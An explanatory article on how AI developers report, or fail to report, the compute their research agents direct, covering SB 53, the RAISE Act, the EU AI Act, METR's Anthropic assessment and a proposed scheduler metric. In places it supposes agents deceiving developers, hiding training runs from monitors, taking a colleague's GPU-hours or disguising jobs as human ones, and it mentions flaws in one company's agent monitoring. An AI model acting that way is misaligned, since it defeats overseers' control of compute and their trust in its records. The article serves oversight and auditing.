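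## What developers report about the compute their agents use

Outsiders can't see how a developer divides its chips between people and agents, so they depend on what the company reports. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require large developers to report on the risks of their most capable models, but none specifically requires them to report how much compute their agents direct. Companies have volunteered some related figures, and one from Anthropic may come close to measuring this.

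### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which should include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, review it every year. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

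The duty to report on internal use is the part of the law most relevant to research agents. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model evades its developer's control. A company that took this risk seriously might well discuss its agents' compute budgets in its assessment, but the assessment could be complete without them.

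Developers must report certain incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that hid a large training run from the company's monitors might qualify, but one that took 50 GPU-hours from a colleague's account to finish an experiment probably wouldn't.

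The public might not hear about either case. According to the bill summary on Plural Policy, a website that tracks legislation, developers can submit their risk summaries confidentially, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

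California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic spends that much on compute about every 13 minutes, so the fine is a weak incentive, but a public lawsuit could harm a company much more by damaging its reputation.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, the agreed version applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, whereas the bill legislators originally passed covered companies based on how much they had spent on training compute.

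Developers covered by the act must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Like California's law, the act covers agents' compute indirectly, through risk management and incidents. The shorter deadline is useful because an agent can use a lot of compute in 15 days. It also seems workable, since OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack two days after the alert that exposed it.

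Neither state's rules are certain to last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their providers must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that the EU requires companies to disclose information directly to regulators, while SB 53 requires them to publish transparency reports.

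The Act lets the Commission enforce these rules from August 2026 and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Google, these fines are a far larger threat than either American law.

Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Signatories also agree to consider loss of control, including the risk that a model creates or improves other AI systems without human direction. A careful report on that risk might describe a company's research agents and perhaps their compute budgets.

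The only compute figure that companies must report under the AI Act is the total used to train a model. If a company reports that training took 5 × 10^26 calculations, the AI Office cannot tell from that figure who chose the experiments run before training.

The Act also applies mainly to models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes falls outside the rules, unless the company needs the model to supply a product or the model affects people's rights. Most of the agents in OpenAI's July incident ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It is unclear whether the Act covers such a model, even though it could do much of a company's research.

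### What the companies have volunteered

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described evidence about automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The releases have become more detailed since then. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave previously unreported data about the work the company delegates to AI systems, and OpenAI published its usage figures in September and November.

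Anthropic also proposed standard measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. They cover how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee agents, and how a company allocates its compute. The table compares the four largest American developers' known disclosures about their own research compute.

| Developer | Inference used by agents | Experiments launched by agents | Share of research compute directed by agents | Unauthorised use |
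|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dollars per researcher per day | Experiments per person, with no separate count for agents | No figure known | Detailed account of the July incident, without GPU-hours |
| Anthropic | Number of agents running, with no total cost known | Costs of single projects | Possibly 12% in one week of July | No figure known |
| Google DeepMind | No figure known | No figure known | Agents control a share of unstated size | No figure known |
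| Meta | No figure known | No figure known | No figure known | No figure known |

OpenAI has been the most open about inference, though it notes that its figures cover most but not all agent use. Its report on the August restrictions also shows that it can sort the GPUs used in at least some of its training work by class of model. OpenAI would only need to add one more label to each job to sort the same GPU-hours by whether a person or an agent chose the job.

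EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and "AI-driven research and development" took about 12%. If the 12% means compute that agents directed, it is the closest published figure for how much compute the company's agents use. Research was costing Anthropic about $26 billion a year at the time, so 12% would come to about $3.1 billion a year. That would rent about 130,000 H100s continuously at $2.74 an hour each.

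This reading is unreliable because press accounts disagree about what the 12% measures. "AI-driven" could mean that agents chose the experiments, or only that they wrote the code and launched jobs a person had specified. The figure might also include the agents' own inference. Even so, if the share that agents direct is anywhere near 12%, the earlier illustrative figure of 1% was much too low for Anthropic by July.

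The costs reported for single projects are easier to interpret, but their total is very small. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the nine agents in Anthropic's $18,000 project closed 97% of a gap in model performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. Companies prefer to publish projects that go this well, so a few examples could mislead readers about how agents generally use compute.

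Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have disclosed much less. Both gave METR private information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but that report does not break down agents' compute by company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how outsiders can estimate the total compute that each developer uses for research and inference. Outsiders have no comparable way to estimate how much of that compute agents direct, because a data centre uses electricity in much the same way whether a person or an agent chose the job.

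### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment in autumn 2026 shows how much more an outsider can learn with a developer's help. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training compute, headcount, AI use and test results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented". The access included figures for the compute used in each area of training and forecasts for a future model.

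METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

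When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. A reader with only the public numbers could reasonably infer a much smaller acceleration than METR did.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But researchers also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute to test their ideas, and that this extra compute deserves part of the credit. He uses a model in which

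software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. If the company keeps its compute fixed instead, progress rises by only 46%. Using this kind of calculation, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since Anthropic may have bought the compute only because AI gave it more experiments worth running. It also depends on how quickly Anthropic's research compute grew. Outsiders could at least check that growth if companies regularly published how much compute they use for experiments.

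#### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. It withheld most of METR's key evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping its rivals. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks.

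Details about bottlenecks would probably be the most useful for judging compute budgets, because they might show whether research delays come from waiting for experiments or for people. If they come from waiting for experiments, Anthropic has more reason to give its agents larger budgets.

Anthropic's stated reason is plausible. A rival that learned which training methods were producing the fastest gains could copy them, which would also undermine Amodei's call for slower progress. But a company could give the same reason for removing almost any specific evidence that its research was accelerating. The public then has to trust METR, which has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

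METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR therefore did not verify Anthropic's estimate of 6% for safety work. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as a lack of time, but it had chosen to measure this figure and had encouraged other companies to measure it too.

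#### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

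The public wording was accurate but gave readers too much confidence. If a company's estimate is 1.97, with a wide margin of error, there is a nearly even chance that the true value is above a threshold of two. Readers told only that the estimate is below two would likely assume the chance is much smaller.

METR had also complained in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same subject and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

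### Proposals for required reporting

OpenAI argues that governments should require it and other companies to "publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement), which would make some of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. It hopes its own reports will encourage a norm of disclosure and help companies agree on measurement standards.

A company that volunteers an alarming figure may attract criticism that a silent competitor avoids, even if the competitor's figure is worse. A legal duty to report would remove this incentive to stay silent. But the proposal would improve reporting on compute only if the required measures included it. OpenAI has not specified that companies should report the share of experiments their agents direct, and companies could instead track their progress through lines of code and test scores. OpenAI also says it will balance its own openness against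 protecting security and proprietary information.

Anthropic's proposed measurements are closer to what is needed because they include compute allocation. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and thinks it could help governments or companies coordinate a slowdown.

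An auditor can check a company's total compute by comparing its claimed GPU-hours with its bills from cloud providers or the electricity its data centres use. How the company divides that compute is harder to check. A cloud provider can confirm that 10,000 chips ran all week, but not whether they were doing safety research or whether an agent chose the experiments. For that, an auditor would need access to the company's own records.

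Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to let them monitor measures such as compute allocation. The value of this arrangement will depend on whether the company can still drop a check halfway through, as it did with METR.

Others favour compulsion. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see METR's full report and endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could reveal a great deal once, but a government would need regular reports to follow a trend. Tadepalli thinks his analysis supports rules that restrict research compute. To enforce such rules, a regulator would first have to agree with companies on what counts as research compute, so his proposal would require much of the same reporting.

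### Secrecy, security and unclear definitions

Companies have a reasonable interest in hiding what they are testing. If a developer reported that half its experimental compute had moved to a new kind of training, competitors would learn where it expected progress. The share of compute that agents direct reveals much less, because it doesn't identify the experiments. Competitors might still infer from it that agents had become good enough to trust with large budgets. But OpenAI has already published its agents' success rates, which reveal something similar, and Anthropic has had to disclose its compute spending to investors. Publishing the figure three months late would also make it less useful to competitors while preserving most of its value to the public.

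The security objection is stronger for detailed records than for totals. A list of jobs, with their locations and access rights, could help an attacker find model weights. Detailed monitoring rules could also help a misaligned agent, since the rules may end up in future models' training data. A single percentage for the whole company would not help either of them much. Regulators could receive the supporting records confidentially, as they already do with other information under SB 53.

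Unclear definitions are the most serious problem. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find the best learning rate for a model, and the agent chooses and runs 200 jobs. If the researcher had listed the 200 settings in advance, the agent would only have carried out instructions. In the original case, one company might report the jobs as human-directed because the researcher chose the question, while another might report them as agent-directed because the agent chose the settings.

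Companies will also be tempted to choose whichever definition suits them, since a high share may impress investors but worry regulators. An executive who wanted a lower figure could have staff click "approve" on each job, whether or not they read it. These problems make a vague measure such as "AI-led research" hard to compare between companies, but they matter less for a figure based on a specific event that the scheduler can record.

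### A figure that a scheduler could count

The most informative single figure would be the share of experimental compute used by jobs that an agent chose and no person individually approved before they started. It measures directly how far premise 3 has come true, and it gives large jobs their proper weight:

share = GPU-hours of unapproved agent jobs ÷ GPU-hours of all experimental jobs

A scheduler already records how many chips each job used and for how long. The developer would need to add two fields to record whether a person or an agent chose the job and who, if anyone, approved it. Agents would need their own credentials, because the scheduler could not distinguish an agent's job from a researcher's if both used the same account. The developer could then add up the hours each quarter, convert different chips into H100-equivalents, and leave out the final training runs of released models.

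The table gives an invented week on a small cluster.

| Jobs | Number | Size of each | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by an agent, without approval | 1,000 | 8 GPUs for 2 hours | 16,000 |
| Chosen by an agent, approved by a person | 10 | 512 GPUs for 3 hours | 15,360 |
| Chosen by a person | 1 | 1,024 GPUs for a week | 172,032 |

Agents chose all but one of the 1,011 jobs, but the jobs they chose without human approval used only 7.9% of the compute. Including the jobs that people approved would raise that share to 15.4%. A company could therefore roughly double or halve its reported share by changing whether it counts approved jobs, so every company needs to follow the same rule.

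The developer would also have to attribute reserved machines correctly. SkyPilot's agent had 16 chips to itself for a night, which the scheduler on some clusters would record as one long job that a person had approved. If the agent decides what runs on the chips, all 128 GPU-hours should count as the agent's, even though a person granted them.

The figure would probably understate agents' influence, because it would exclude jobs that a person approved after a two-second glance or by relying entirely on an agent's account of earlier experiments. Publishing the typical time that people spend on an approval would make hasty approvals easier to spot, but a scheduler can't record how much a person's judgement depended on the agent's account.

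It would also miss an agent that disguised its jobs as a person's. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. An auditor could look for disguised jobs by sampling jobs labelled as human, in proportion to the GPU-hours they used, and asking the people named whether they had chosen to run them. If 10 out of 200 answers were no, the auditor would estimate that about 5% of the compute labelled as human was mislabelled, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 9%.
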